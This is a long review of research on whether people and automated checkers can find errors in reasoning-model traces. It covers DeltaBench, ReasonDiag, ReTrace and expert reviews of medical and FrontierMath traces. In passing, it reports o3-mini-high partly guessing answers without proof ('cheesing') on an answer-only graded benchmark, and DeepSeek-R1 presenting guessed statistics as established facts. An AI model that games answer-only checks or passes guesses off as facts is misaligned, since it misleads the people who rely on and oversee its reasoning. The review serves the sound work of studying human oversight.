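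People noticed that something was wrong at least 92% of the time in every format, counting those who answered "I cannot determine". The formats differed much more in how often people could point to the error. The percentages in the middle column leave out everyone who didn't choose a step. With those people included, the faulty step was found in 88% of the simple explanations with an error (21 of 24) and 50% of the explanations with a plan and an error (12 of 24).

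The difference in localization between these two formats is probably not due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.004 for 21 of 22 against 12 of 21. But the test treats the judgments as independent, and this pair is one of 15 that could have been compared. The evidence for a difference in false alarms is much weaker. Two of 26 people flagged a sound simple explanation, and five of 26 flagged a sound explanation with a plan (p = 0.42).

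Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that don't help them verify the reasoning, but participants seem to have had a fair idea of which formats helped them locate errors. Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format overall, with 13 of 50 votes, against 11 for the simple explanation. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, only 5 people chose Plan-and-Solve. The series of smaller problems, which had the second-best localization, got the most votes (13).

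### Why was the detection rate so high?

Lim and colleagues' participants noticed far more errors than those in *Critical or Compliant?* did. One of several likely reasons is that Lim's participants saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could compare a faulty version with a sound one, which real users usually can't do.

The problems also had definite answers, and many could be checked with simple arithmetic. It is harder to be sure that a step in a moral judgment is wrong. Lim and colleagues did not plant any omissions, the errors people missed most often in the other experiment.

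The formats didn't all contain the same mix of errors either. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the series of smaller problems and the template format, because the other formats were harder to edit cleanly. So some of the differences between formats may come from the mix of errors rather than the format.

People often found the faulty step without identifying what was wrong with it, which a user needs to know to correct the answer. They chose the right kind of error in 43 of the 109 cases where they found the step (39%), and in none of the 12 such cases with Plan-and-Solve.

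### From four steps to thousands of words

Both experiments used prompted explanations instead of full traces, and Lim and colleagues' explanations averaged 3.8 steps. Full traces can be much longer. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a collection of traces for testing how well models find errors. These traces average 4,418 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, and the longest has 13,246.

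A longer text gives readers more chances to see errors that aren't there. People flagged 7.7% of the sound simple explanations, which had 3.8 steps. If they were just as likely to flag each step of a sound text with 16 steps, they would flag about 29% of such texts. With the 19.2% rate for Plan-and-Solve, they would flag about 59%. Real readers may behave differently, for example by reading long texts less carefully and missing more errors.

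Self-corrections make it harder to say what counts as an error. The coat trace, for example, opens with a false claim that the next sentence corrects. A reader who stopped at the first false statement would reject a correct answer. In a long trace, the correction may come pages later, or the model may return to the false claim after correcting it.

People also disagree about where to look. In *When the Chain Breaks*, some participants started with the model's plan, others went to the key assumptions or results, and one looked for errors in repetitive passages. Lim and colleagues asked which step was most important for the answer and found little agreement, even though their texts were short. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

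Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* often checked a step by searching the web or comparing it with what they already knew. This is sensible but takes time, and readers who can check only a few steps of a long trace have to choose them well. One participant wanted a tool that "reviews each step and flags possible errors".

Palod and colleagues came closest to testing whether readers can find the faulty step in a long trace, but their readers only had to judge the answer, and some may have rejected it without finding a particular mistake. In a proper test, people would read traces whose errors experts had already located and mark the first faulty step that the model never corrected.

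### What experts found in 1,236 long traces

DeltaBench (He et al.) could supply such traces. Its traces come from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. About half are solutions to mathematics problems, and the rest cover programming, science and general reasoning.

GPT-4 divided each trace into sections, one for each smaller task, such as analysing the problem or checking a result. The average trace had 16 sections. People with master's degrees or doctorates in the relevant subjects then read each section and recorded

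- whether it tried a new approach;
- whether it helped towards the right answer;
- whether it contained an error, and if so, the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction;
- whether the model reconsidered earlier work, and whether this was successful.

Three annotators and two reviewers worked on each trace, and five more people spot-checked the collection. The work cost about $15 per trace. Ordinary users don't have this help, and they often lack the knowledge to do the same work alone.

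The types of error varied by subject. In mathematics, 25.3% were reasoning errors, 15.7% were misunderstandings of the problem and 15.4% were calculation errors. In programming, errors of form, such as breaking code formatting rules, were also common (16.7%). In physics, chemistry and biology, misunderstandings were most common (20.4%), while knowledge gaps and reasoning errors each made up 17.3%. In the general problems, 43% were reasoning errors.

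Calculation errors made up 17.9% of QwQ's errors and 3.1% of R1's, so a reader who only checks the arithmetic will miss most errors, even in mathematics. This is another reason to be careful with Lim and colleagues' results, because wrong calculations were one of the two kinds of error they planted.

On average, 27% of the sections in a trace didn't help reach the right answer. He and colleagues classed about 67.8% of the models' attempts to reconsider their work as useless, meaning they didn't lead to the right answer. R1 had the highest share of successful attempts.

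These figures probably make self-corrections look less useful than they usually are. He and colleagues wanted material for testing error detection, so they used automatic checks to select traces that were likely to contain errors. If a trace ends with a wrong answer, its self-corrections can't have led to the right one.

### Can a model find the error for the reader?

The models that He and colleagues tested in early 2025 weren't good at this. They measured success with

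F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P, called precision, is the share of flagged sections that really are faulty, and R, called recall, is the share of faulty sections that the model flags. They calculated F1 for each trace and took the average.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 37.4% | 57.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.4% | 49.9% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.7% | 29.2% | 28.4% |
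| o1-preview | 30.6% | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| o1-mini | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9% |

Even the best model missed over 40% of the faulty sections, and a reader who checked the sections it flagged would have found most of them sound. The reasoning models in the table did worse than the two ordinary models listed above them.

Models were noticeably worse at finding errors in traces of 4,000–7,000 tokens than in traces of 1,000–3,000. Most were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors, where the model that wrote the trace chose a bad approach. R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models, so asking a model to check its own trace may be less useful than asking a different one.

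*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) later improved on this with ARES, a system that checks, claim by claim, whether the reasoning so far supports the next claim. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, ARES had the highest average F1 on DeltaBench of the methods compared. A judge given the whole trace at once did poorly, apparently because the long text was confusing. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, as the judge, ARES scored slightly below a simpler method because the model accepted the next claim too often.

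Newer models do well on a different test, Hard2Verify, which has 200 solutions to advanced math competition problems. In the average solution, people marked about 3.9 of the 9.3 steps as faulty. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 83.9 out of 100 for GPT-5.4 and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. This score combines the share of faulty steps a model flags with the share of sound steps it doesn't flag, so it can't be compared directly with the F1 scores on DeltaBench. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed 37.5% of the faulty ones.

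One of their examples shows how much work a single step can take to check. A solution claims that, apart from r = 1, every root of the equation

r^k + r^(k−1) + … + r − k = 0

has an absolute value below 1. The rest of that part of the solution depends on this. For k = 2, however, the equation is r² + r − 2 = 0, or (r − 1)(r + 2) = 0, which has the root −2. A reader who thinks of trying k = 2 can find the error in a minute. Someone who just reads the sentence has no obvious reason to doubt it.

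In this example, an AI judge had found the mistake and explained it. Such an explanation can itself be useful, at least to another model. Wang and colleagues had a model retry 877 competition solutions in which their judges had flagged a problem. It reached the right answer 71.2% of the time when told only which steps were suspect, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong and how serious it was. An explanation might matter more to a person, who can check it before believing the warning.

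## Which ways of displaying a trace help people check it?

Breaking a short solution into linked steps, with the question beside it, helps people find a planted error. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), people who saw a solution as a diagram identified the faulty step 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people who read it as plain text.

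People find redesigned displays of full traces easier to use than the original text, but there is no good evidence yet that these displays help them catch more wrong answers.

### What readers struggle with

*When the Chain Breaks* began with a survey of nine experienced users of reasoning models. Each read a trace that contained errors, then tried to understand it, find the wrong steps and explain their causes. They complained about the length, losing the thread at self-corrections, and abrupt jumps between steps. One said that the model "usually forgets the operational logic used earlier". Participants wanted a shorter text in which the main assumptions and turning points stood out.

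Participants started in different places and relied on outside checks, so a display that suits all of them would have to let people start anywhere in the trace and give them evidence about individual claims.

These complaints come from people who already read traces. Eight of the nine read them sometimes or often, and five were researchers in AI or related fields. Someone who never opens the thinking panel may have a different problem, such as not knowing that there is anything to check.

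### How a program can flag suspect steps

The system that came out of this survey, ReasonDiag, splits a trace into sentences. GPT-5 labels what each sentence does, such as recalling a fact, calculating or rechecking, and decides whether it makes a claim that someone could check. For each such claim, GPT-5 also lists the earlier claims it depends on. The system then runs two checks:

- A fact-checking program searches the web. It flags the claim if the sources contradict it, disagree with each other or don't mention it.
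- GPT-5 translates the claim and the earlier claims behind it into formulas, and a logic program tests whether the claim follows from them.

In one example, the question is how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives 1992 as the launch year and subtracts it from 2025. Hubble launched in 1990, so the web search should catch the error. The logic check should not flag the subtraction, because it follows from the stated date, but the display can still show that the subtraction depends on a false claim.

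Users see the trace as a row of dots, one for each sentence. Red dots mark errors, and red arcs connect each error to later sentences that rely on it. A second view groups the sentences into sections with short summaries. Users can click a flagged step to see the evidence against it or the claims it depends on, and they can always go back to the original text.

Because models sometimes correct themselves, a false statement in a trace may do no harm, and the arcs help readers judge whether it did. One participant, a mathematics student, examined a trace of 97 steps. Some of the red dots had no long arcs leading from them, and the sentences after them expressed doubt and referred back to the error. She concluded that the model had detected these mistakes and tried to fix them. But the final answer did depend on an error, which she found by following the links back to a subtraction in which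 the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

In the coat trace, the claim that the two changes cancel would also be red, but no arc should connect it to the final answer of 75 euros.

### How often are the flags right?

Most of ReasonDiag's flags are false alarms. The researchers tested it on 13 traces from DeltaBench, the collection of long, expert-annotated traces. Ten people labelled 1,171 checkable statements as right or wrong, counting an error even if the model later corrected it. The table compares ReasonDiag with two simpler methods that also used GPT-5.

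| Method | Share of flags that were right (precision) | Share of errors flagged (recall) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 30.6% | 80.1% | 38.6% |
| Yes-or-no judgment on each sentence | 43.2% | 65.8% | 47.0% |
| DeltaBench's instructions, adapted to sentences | 5.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

ReasonDiag found four in five errors, but about seven in ten of its flags were wrong. The simple yes-or-no judgment missed more errors but had a better F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right. These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between traces. In 5 of the 13 traces, at most 13% of ReasonDiag's flags were right.

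The researchers chose this balance on purpose. If the system misses an error, the user may have to search the whole trace for it, while a false flag only requires the user to check one statement. The choice is reasonable if there are few false flags and users can recognize them.

But if ReasonDiag wrongly flags an early claim, it may also flag later claims that depend on it, and 44% of its false flags arose this way. One trace included the true claim that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is the difference between two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and so on). For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, which is 21 − 6. The fact-checking program found a similar claim with a different meaning and treated it as a refutation, which set off a run of 18 flags. Another run in the same trace covered 98 steps, and only 8% of the flags in the whole trace were correct.

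*When the Chain Breaks* argues that users can trace such a run back to its source and dismiss it all at once. That works if they can judge the first claim. Anyone can test the claim about triangular numbers on a few examples, but a claim about drug interactions or contract law is harder to check. The users who most need a checker may therefore be the least able to tell when the checker is wrong.

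In a long trace, even an accurate checker will raise false alarms. The 13 traces had an average of 90 checkable statements. Suppose a checker wrongly flags only 2% of sound statements, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one flag in a completely sound trace of this length is

1 − 0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 84%.

Someone who rejected every answer with a flag in its trace would then reject most of the correct answers. A flag is useful for showing a reader where to look, but its presence alone is very weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

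Users might also stop checking unflagged statements, even though ReasonDiag missed a fifth of the errors. *Critical or Compliant?* warns against relying on models alone to check reasoning, because models, like people, often overlook omissions. ReasonDiag's logic check might catch more of them, since a claim usually doesn't follow from the earlier ones if a needed step is missing. But it also flags small leaps and unstated assumptions that most readers would accept.

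### What users thought of the flags

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces after a guided tour. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it 6.25 on average for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. The paper doesn't report how many errors they found, and nobody read the same traces as plain text for comparison, so the ratings don't support its claim that ReasonDiag works better than reading the text alone. Both traces led to wrong answers or contained serious errors, so the interviews can't show whether false flags would lead people to reject a right answer.

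Participants found factual errors easy to confirm when the system showed them evidence. Logical errors took longer, and one person said finding the cause still required a "fair amount of reasoning". Several complained that the system marked errors without fixing them. Another participant said that when many lines crossed, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

Participants also wanted separate flags for missing evidence and contradicting evidence. ReasonDiag now treats a claim that no source mentions the same as one that sources refute. Separating them would be useful because users could give more weight to flags for contradicting evidence.

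In the second trace, DeepSeek-R1 tried to recall baseball statistics from 1977. It first qualified them with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", then used them as established facts. One participant discovered this by following the links from the answer back to its source. A reader who sees only the later statements has no sign that the model was guessing.

### A short solution as steps, code or a diagram

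Zhou and Nguyen's group worked with much shorter texts. One of their questions concerns a bathroom with 10 tiles along its width and 20 along its length, each 6 inches long, and asks for the area in square feet. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. Zhou and colleagues displayed solutions like this in four ways:

| Display | What the reader sees |
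|---|---|
| Plain text | The whole solution in paragraphs |
| Steps | One step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back |
| Program | A line of simplified code for each step, and a list of the current values |
| Diagram | Numbers in boxes, with lines for the operations that connect them |

The last three also had a panel with the question and a short list of its key numbers. Each quantity had its own colour across the question, the list and the solution, so a reader could, for example, follow the 60 inches from the tiles to the conversion into feet and notice if the solution divided by 10 instead of 12.

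In the experiment, 125 undergraduates each saw ten solutions in one of the four displays. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, said which step was wrong.

| | Plain text | Steps | Program | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

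All three interactive displays were significantly better than plain text on the first two measures. The three did not differ significantly from one another, at least for verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show that a diagram is better than a list of steps.

The differences in time may well be due to chance. The standard deviations were about 40 seconds. If these describe differences between people, then with about 31 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 10 seconds, which is more than the diagram's 7-second advantage. None of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents the interactive displays as faster.

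The paper also reports the same overall test statistic, 13.12, for verdicts, faulty steps and time, so at least two of the three are probably mistakes. The separate comparisons with plain text have different values for each measure, so the main result doesn't depend on this statistic.

### Did people find errors or just expect them?

The 85.6% "error detection rate" that Zhou and colleagues report is the share of correct verdicts on all ten solutions, nine of which were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. The figure therefore can't show whether a display helped people find errors or just made them more suspicious.

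Each participant judged only one sound solution, which gives about 31 such judgments per group, too few for a good estimate of false alarms. Zhou and colleagues wanted to include nine types of error and feared that a balanced set of 18 solutions would tire people. But they could have used a more even mix of sound and flawed solutions by showing each person fewer types of error and varying the types between people.

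Identifying the faulty step is better evidence, because suspicion alone doesn't help people find it. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. People identified the faulty step 19 percentage points more often with the diagram than with plain text, which is hard to explain unless the diagram helped them follow the solution better.

It is less clear which feature helped, because the three interactive displays differed from plain text in layout, colours, controls and their list of key numbers all at once. The three had similar results, so the features they shared may matter more than the diagram or the code. An experiment could test this by adding the list of key numbers and the colours to the plain text. If most of the benefit remained, developers could get it without turning the reasoning into a diagram.

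Participants were most satisfied with the diagram, but the step display was their first choice for studying mathematics. As in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, people may not prefer the format that helps them most.

### Would this work for a reasoning model?

These solutions have little in common with the traces of reasoning models. The errors came from a prepared collection and included wrong calculations, confused units and missing steps. The problems were for school pupils, and the participants had all taken mathematics beyond high school, so most could probably have solved the problems themselves. The solutions were only a few steps long and contained no false starts or self-corrections.

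A diagram of a long trace would have far more boxes, and ReasonDiag's users already had trouble with crowded links. It would also need a way to show abandoned attempts. In the coat problem, 80 is both the original price and an answer the model reaches and then rejects. If the diagram shows both without marking the answer as rejected, it could confuse the reader more than the text does.

Zhou and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each solution into structured text, with the planted error already marked, and then into the four displays. A product would have to generate these displays from solutions whose errors aren't marked. If a model misread the question, its list of key numbers could repeat the misreading, and a reader who checked the solution against that list would find no mismatch. The reader could still check the original question, but the list is meant to save people from rereading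 it.

### Highlights can make a wrong answer look right

Colours can also make people less critical. Zhou and colleagues based their matching colours partly on *HoT* (2025), in which the model highlights facts in the question and the places where its explanation uses them. *HoT* had people check models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with and without highlights.

The highlights made people faster. They also made people better at recognizing right answers, raising the share they judged correctly from 78.8% to 84.5%. But people became worse at recognizing wrong answers, and with highlights they caught only 54.8% of them. *HoT* concludes that highlights tend to make people believe an answer is accurate.

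According to the paper, models are more often right than wrong, so highlights can still increase the total number of correct verdicts. But they don't help people catch wrong answers.

The problem probably arises because a highlight shows where a number came from but not whether the model used it correctly. A faulty solution to the coat problem might apply the 25% to the wrong price, and the 25% would still have the same colour in the question and the solution.

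Zhou and colleagues' results don't rule out the same effect in their displays. Their participants saw one wrong solution after another and may have come to expect errors. If colours made the solutions look more convincing, that expectation could have hidden the effect. A test with mostly right answers would be closer to what users of a good model experience.

### Dividing a full trace into phases

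*ReTrace* is more relevant to reasoning models because it used traces from DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each trace into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, rechecking it and giving the final answer. These phases were adapted from the stages that Marjanović and colleagues described. Gemini also wrote a one-sentence summary of each phase and of the smaller parts within it.

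Users could view the result as nested blocks or as a timeline. The block display fills the screen with one block for each phase. Clicking a block opens smaller blocks, and clicking those opens the original lines of the trace. In the timeline, the length of each phase depends on its number of steps. The blocks make it easier to see how the parts fit together, while the timeline makes it easier to see the order of the phases and how much of the trace each one takes up.

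Rechecking can take up a surprisingly large share of a trace. R1 was asked how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The answer is 48 + 24 = 72, but 65% of the steps in R1's trace were rechecking. For a question about the number of years between two events, the share was 88%.

Eighteen people each worked with three traces, one as plain text, one as blocks and one as a timeline.

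| | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participant's summary (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of rechecking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Ease of the task (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Judged the answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

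The figures for summaries, estimates, ease and workload are medians. Compared with plain text, the blocks significantly reduced workload and the timeline made the task significantly easier. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the new displays, and one participant said the plain text was like "a book without chapters".

The evidence of better understanding is weaker. Both displays showed the share of rechecking, so people could read it off the screen instead of estimating it themselves. They could also draw on Gemini's summaries when they wrote their own. The displays help someone who wants to know how the model approached the problem, but better estimates and summaries don't show that people examined the reasoning more closely. People using the timeline were no better at finding the point where the model became confident, and tasks took about as long with any display.

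The new displays also didn't help people judge the answers, because almost everyone judged them correctly with plain text too. The questions were easy enough for people to answer themselves, and R1 probably answered all three correctly, in which case there were no wrong answers to catch.

*ReTrace* argues that showing loops and repeated checks helps people trust a model to the right degree. Some participants did notice these patterns. One was surprised by how much of the trace was re-evaluation, and another pointed out that R1 had already solved the problems in the second phase. But nearly every verdict in the study was correct, so it can't show whether noticing these patterns would make people more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones. Confidence was also high with all three displays.

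### When the labels mislead

Automatic labels and summaries can be wrong even when they aren't meant to flag errors. *ReTrace* prints the trace for a problem about Betty, who wants a 100-dollar wallet and has 50 dollars. Her parents give her 15 dollars and her grandparents give her 30, so she needs 5 more. R1 finds this answer and checks it several times, always with the same result.

Gemini labelled some of these checks "Correction", although R1 had changed nothing and the system defines that label as only for fixing an assumption or calculation. A user who reads only the labels might think that R1 had found and fixed a mistake. In its summary of the phase, Gemini also wrote that R1 "rigorously verified its initial answer", which makes routine repetition sound impressive.

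A plainer summary would be "Repeated the calculation, reread the question and set up an equation. Got 5 each time." Readers could then see what the model did and decide for themselves how much the checks are worth. People can discover a bad label if they open the original lines in the display, but the labels are meant to save them from having to read everything.

### Letting people steer or look up evidence

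*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) shows the trace as a tree and lets people guide the model as it works. Participants found the tree more useful for analytical questions than for creative or simple factual ones. Some wanted to confirm each new branch, but one felt that a model that asked for so many confirmations couldn't be very good. Requests for confirmation could therefore lower trust even when the model is right.

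Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, tested a system that finds evidence for each claim, sorts it into supporting, neutral and contradictory, and explains how the evidence bears on the claim. Palod and colleagues tested something similar, but their arguments for and against addressed an answer as a whole rather than single claims. Thirteen people used both the *Criticality* system and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and gave better reasons for their decisions with the *Criticality* system. This doesn't show that they caught more errors, because people can give good reasons for a decision that rests on a false claim.

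### Making readers think first

Another approach is to add a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts automatic acceptance, for instance by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In the coat problem, a user who has written down 80 and then sees 75 has a reason to find out where the two calculations differ. Without that first attempt, they might accept whichever number the AI gave.

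According to a short review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce over-reliance more dependably than explanations do, at least when people make a single decision. But in a study with 373 participants, three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of whether psychiatric patients might become violent. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to accept an answer unread. *Who Does What?* (2026) also cites evidence that forcing functions can make over-reliance worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. Users of a checker that raises many false alarms might well tire of it in the same way.

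Another option is to hide part of the solution. In *AI Watchdog*, people who saw a partial solution relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but those who saw the complete solution relied on them least. So hiding steps isn't helpful in itself, and it may remove the step a reader needs to check.

The review also describes a study in which people made better judgments when an AI presented its assessments as questions than when it gave no feedback or explained causes. In the coat problem, a trace checker could display the question "Does the second 25% apply to 80 or to 60?" instead of marking the step as wrong. A false alarm might then do less harm, because the user would answer the question instead of accepting or rejecting a verdict. Nobody seems to have tested this with traces.

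Few studies have combined a forcing function with a trace. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies forcing functions to an AI writing assistant's plans, which set out what the AI will do, not how it reached an answer. The closest case with full traces is the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people had to press a button to see the answer. But they didn't have to write down their own answer, and their low scores may have been due to the different model they used. Merely changing when an explanation appears made no significant difference in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

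In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, everyone committed to a decision first, yet seeing the AI's reasoning still made people agree with the AI more often. Deciding first therefore doesn't cancel the persuasive effect of reasoning. It may weaken that effect, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no group that skipped the first decision.

Committing first also requires readers to have an answer. This is feasible for the coat problem and many everyday questions, but most of the readers in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues couldn't solve the problems. A display could ask those readers for something smaller, such as a rough estimate, the answer's units, or which step they would check first. It is an open question whether such a small commitment is enough to make people read more critically.

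## What do doctors, mathematicians and programmers find when they read traces?

Experts who read traces find problems that the answer alone doesn't show, such as a treatment step the model skipped or a guess in place of a proof. But reasoning that experts rate highly can still come with a wrong answer. In a study of 600 explanations by code-writing models, readers gave most of the models nearly full marks, yet more than 60% of the programs failed their tests.

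Experts also accept wrong advice, though less often than people with less expertise. The best evidence comes from radiologists who read short explanations rather than full traces.

### Seven wrong answers by DeepSeek-R1

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave 100 multiple-choice questions from medical board exams to DeepSeek-R1, which answered 93 correctly. Akbar, who works in medicine, reviewed the reasoning, and the paper discusses each of the seven wrong answers.

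In four of the seven, R1 made the right diagnosis and then chose the wrong treatment. One question was about a 68-year-old man with a blocked artery in his leg. R1's trace correctly identified the condition, attributed the clot to his irregular heartbeat as the probable cause, and stressed that he needed treatment urgently. R1 then chose surgery to remove the clot, but the correct next step was heparin, a drug that keeps clots from growing.

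Much of this trace is medically sound, so someone without medical training would have little reason to object. Lay readers often miss omissions even in explanations only a few sentences long. A doctor who knows what normally comes before surgery can notice that R1 skipped it.

In one case, about a three-week-old baby vomiting bile, R1's trace reached the correct explanation, option A, but its final answer was B. Moëll and colleagues argue that clinicians should therefore see both the trace and the answer. A doctor who saw both could at least notice that they didn't match. But this kind of mismatch occurred only once in 100 questions. In the other six wrong answers, the trace led to the answer R1 gave, so a doctor would have needed enough medical knowledge to spot the error.

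Doctors may also learn more from the trace than from the explanation R1 gives with its answer. On one set of cases in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025), the trace scored 67.6 out of 100 for completeness and the explanation 54.9. The explanation was more efficient (95.9 against 88.2), and the two were about equally factual. These benchmark scores don't show that doctors who read the trace make better decisions.

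Only one clinician reviewed the errors in the study by Moëll and colleagues, so we don't know whether another would have found the same ones. The paper's descriptions also sometimes conflict. In one passage, R1 rules out rare tumours as the cause of a woman's flushing, but in another it attributes the flushing to them. The paper also classes the baby's case as fixation on a blocked intestine, although R1's trace ended with a different cause.

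Akbar also knew these answers were wrong, which makes it easier to find a flaw. A doctor using R1 doesn't know that in advance. The review also gives little information about how often R1 was right for the wrong reasons. Moëll and colleagues call the reasoning behind the correct answers sound, but they discuss only a few of those answers in detail.

### Is a long medical trace a warning?

R1's traces averaged 8,118 characters for wrong answers and 3,648 for right ones (p = 0.032). Only seven answers were wrong, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The published figures give a 95% interval for the gap of about 500 to 8,400 characters.

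Moëll and colleagues suggest 5,000 characters as a practical threshold because shorter responses were usually correct, but R1 was right 93% of the time overall. Judging by the published mean and standard deviation, about 20 correct answers probably had traces longer than 5,000 characters. Even if all seven wrong answers did too, a doctor who rejected every answer with a trace that long would mostly reject correct ones.

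*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in the sciences, nevertheless cites the finding as evidence of a "reasoning length paradox", in which longer traces are more likely to contain logical errors. The link between length and errors is probably real, since most of the results from mathematics also show it. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), which tested 95 models with prompted explanations, also linked failures to longer reasoning. But the threshold is based on seven errors by one model, so it is not a good basis for judging other models' answers.

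### Do two experts find the same errors?

Two experts can agree closely on what kind of error a model made. In *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini*, two ophthalmologists classified the reasoning errors of four models on difficult questions about eye disease. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.885, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. In diagnosis, the most common error for all four models was ignoring an important part of the patient's history or an important sign of disease. In treatment, their most common errors were misreading medical data and choosing an intervention that doctors would not normally try first.

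Experts seem to agree less when they rate reasoning than when they rate answers. *Punching Above Its Weight* compared R1 and o1 on questions about pancreatic cancer. Agreement was 0.813 for ratings of the answers and 0.624 for ratings of how coherent the reasoning was and how well it dealt with errors.

The raters gave full points to the reasoning in 75% of R1's responses and only 5% of o1's, although the two models' answers were about equally accurate. Most of this gap may come from the display, because o1 showed users a summary of its reasoning while R1 showed the full trace.

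These reviews concern models from late 2024 and early 2025. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) gave R1 and a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, the same 162 cases. Without answer options, R1 got 80.9% right and Gemini 88.9%. The researchers asked both models to explain their reasoning and cite literature, and reviewed those explanations rather than the models' full traces.

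R1's explanations averaged 13.1 steps, compared with 4.4 for Gemini, the newer model. About 28% of R1's references were irrelevant to the case, compared with 8% of Gemini's. Wrong answers again tended to come with longer reasoning.

Two clinicians each assessed half of these answers, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed. It also doesn't show whether the reasoning behind the correct diagnoses was sound. A peer reviewer asked about this, and the researchers replied in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* that it was an excellent point but outside the scope of the study.

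### Right answers without a proof

Mathematicians have looked at the reasoning behind right answers. For *Beyond benchmark scores*, a review for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked 14 mathematicians to analyse 29 full traces from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The traces came from its work on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. Users normally can't see full traces, but OpenAI supplied these for the review.

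Thirteen of the 29 traces led to a right answer. In a substantial minority of the 13, the model partly guessed, which Ho and colleagues call "cheesing". In one case, it found a pattern, stated a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer. The mathematician wrote that the model "does not even attempt to prove that conjecture".

The mathematicians rated each of the 13 right answers on how far the model had solved the problem as intended. More than half got the top rating, which means no guessing, so at most six involved any guessing.

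This may not matter to a reader who needs only the number, but someone who wants to use the conjecture in other work could be misled, because a pattern that gives one right answer can still fail elsewhere. A reader couldn't see that risk from the number alone, and might miss it in a summary that presented the conjecture as an established step.

About 75% of the traces, or about 22, also contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. Only 16 traces in all led to wrong answers, so a mathematician who rejected every answer with a hallucination in its trace would have rejected at least six or so correct ones.

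The reviews also show how traces can impress readers. In about two thirds of the reviews, the mathematicians gave the model at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results. One compared it to a graduate student who has read widely and can name many theorems but hasn't absorbed them. The mathematician wrote that this can seem impressive at first, but experts soon see through it. Readers who know less mathematics might not notice the lack of understanding.

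Among the 16 wrong answers, only about three came from reasoning that was very close to correct. In one, the only step left was to add up the results. A mathematician could quickly finish the problem from that trace, rather than starting again as they would with only the wrong answer. Experiments that ask people only to accept or reject an answer don't measure this advantage of full traces.

The proportions may not hold for o3-mini-high in general, because Ho and colleagues didn't have all of its traces. The model is also old, and newer ones solve far more of these problems. Their higher scores don't show that they guess less, because FrontierMath's grading program checks only the final answer.

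In a later review, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, two professional mathematicians tried a stronger model. They found it a generally helpful research assistant, about as good as the best alternatives. But they judged the model's output rather than its full traces, so the review doesn't show what mathematicians find when they read them.

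### Good marks for programs that don't work

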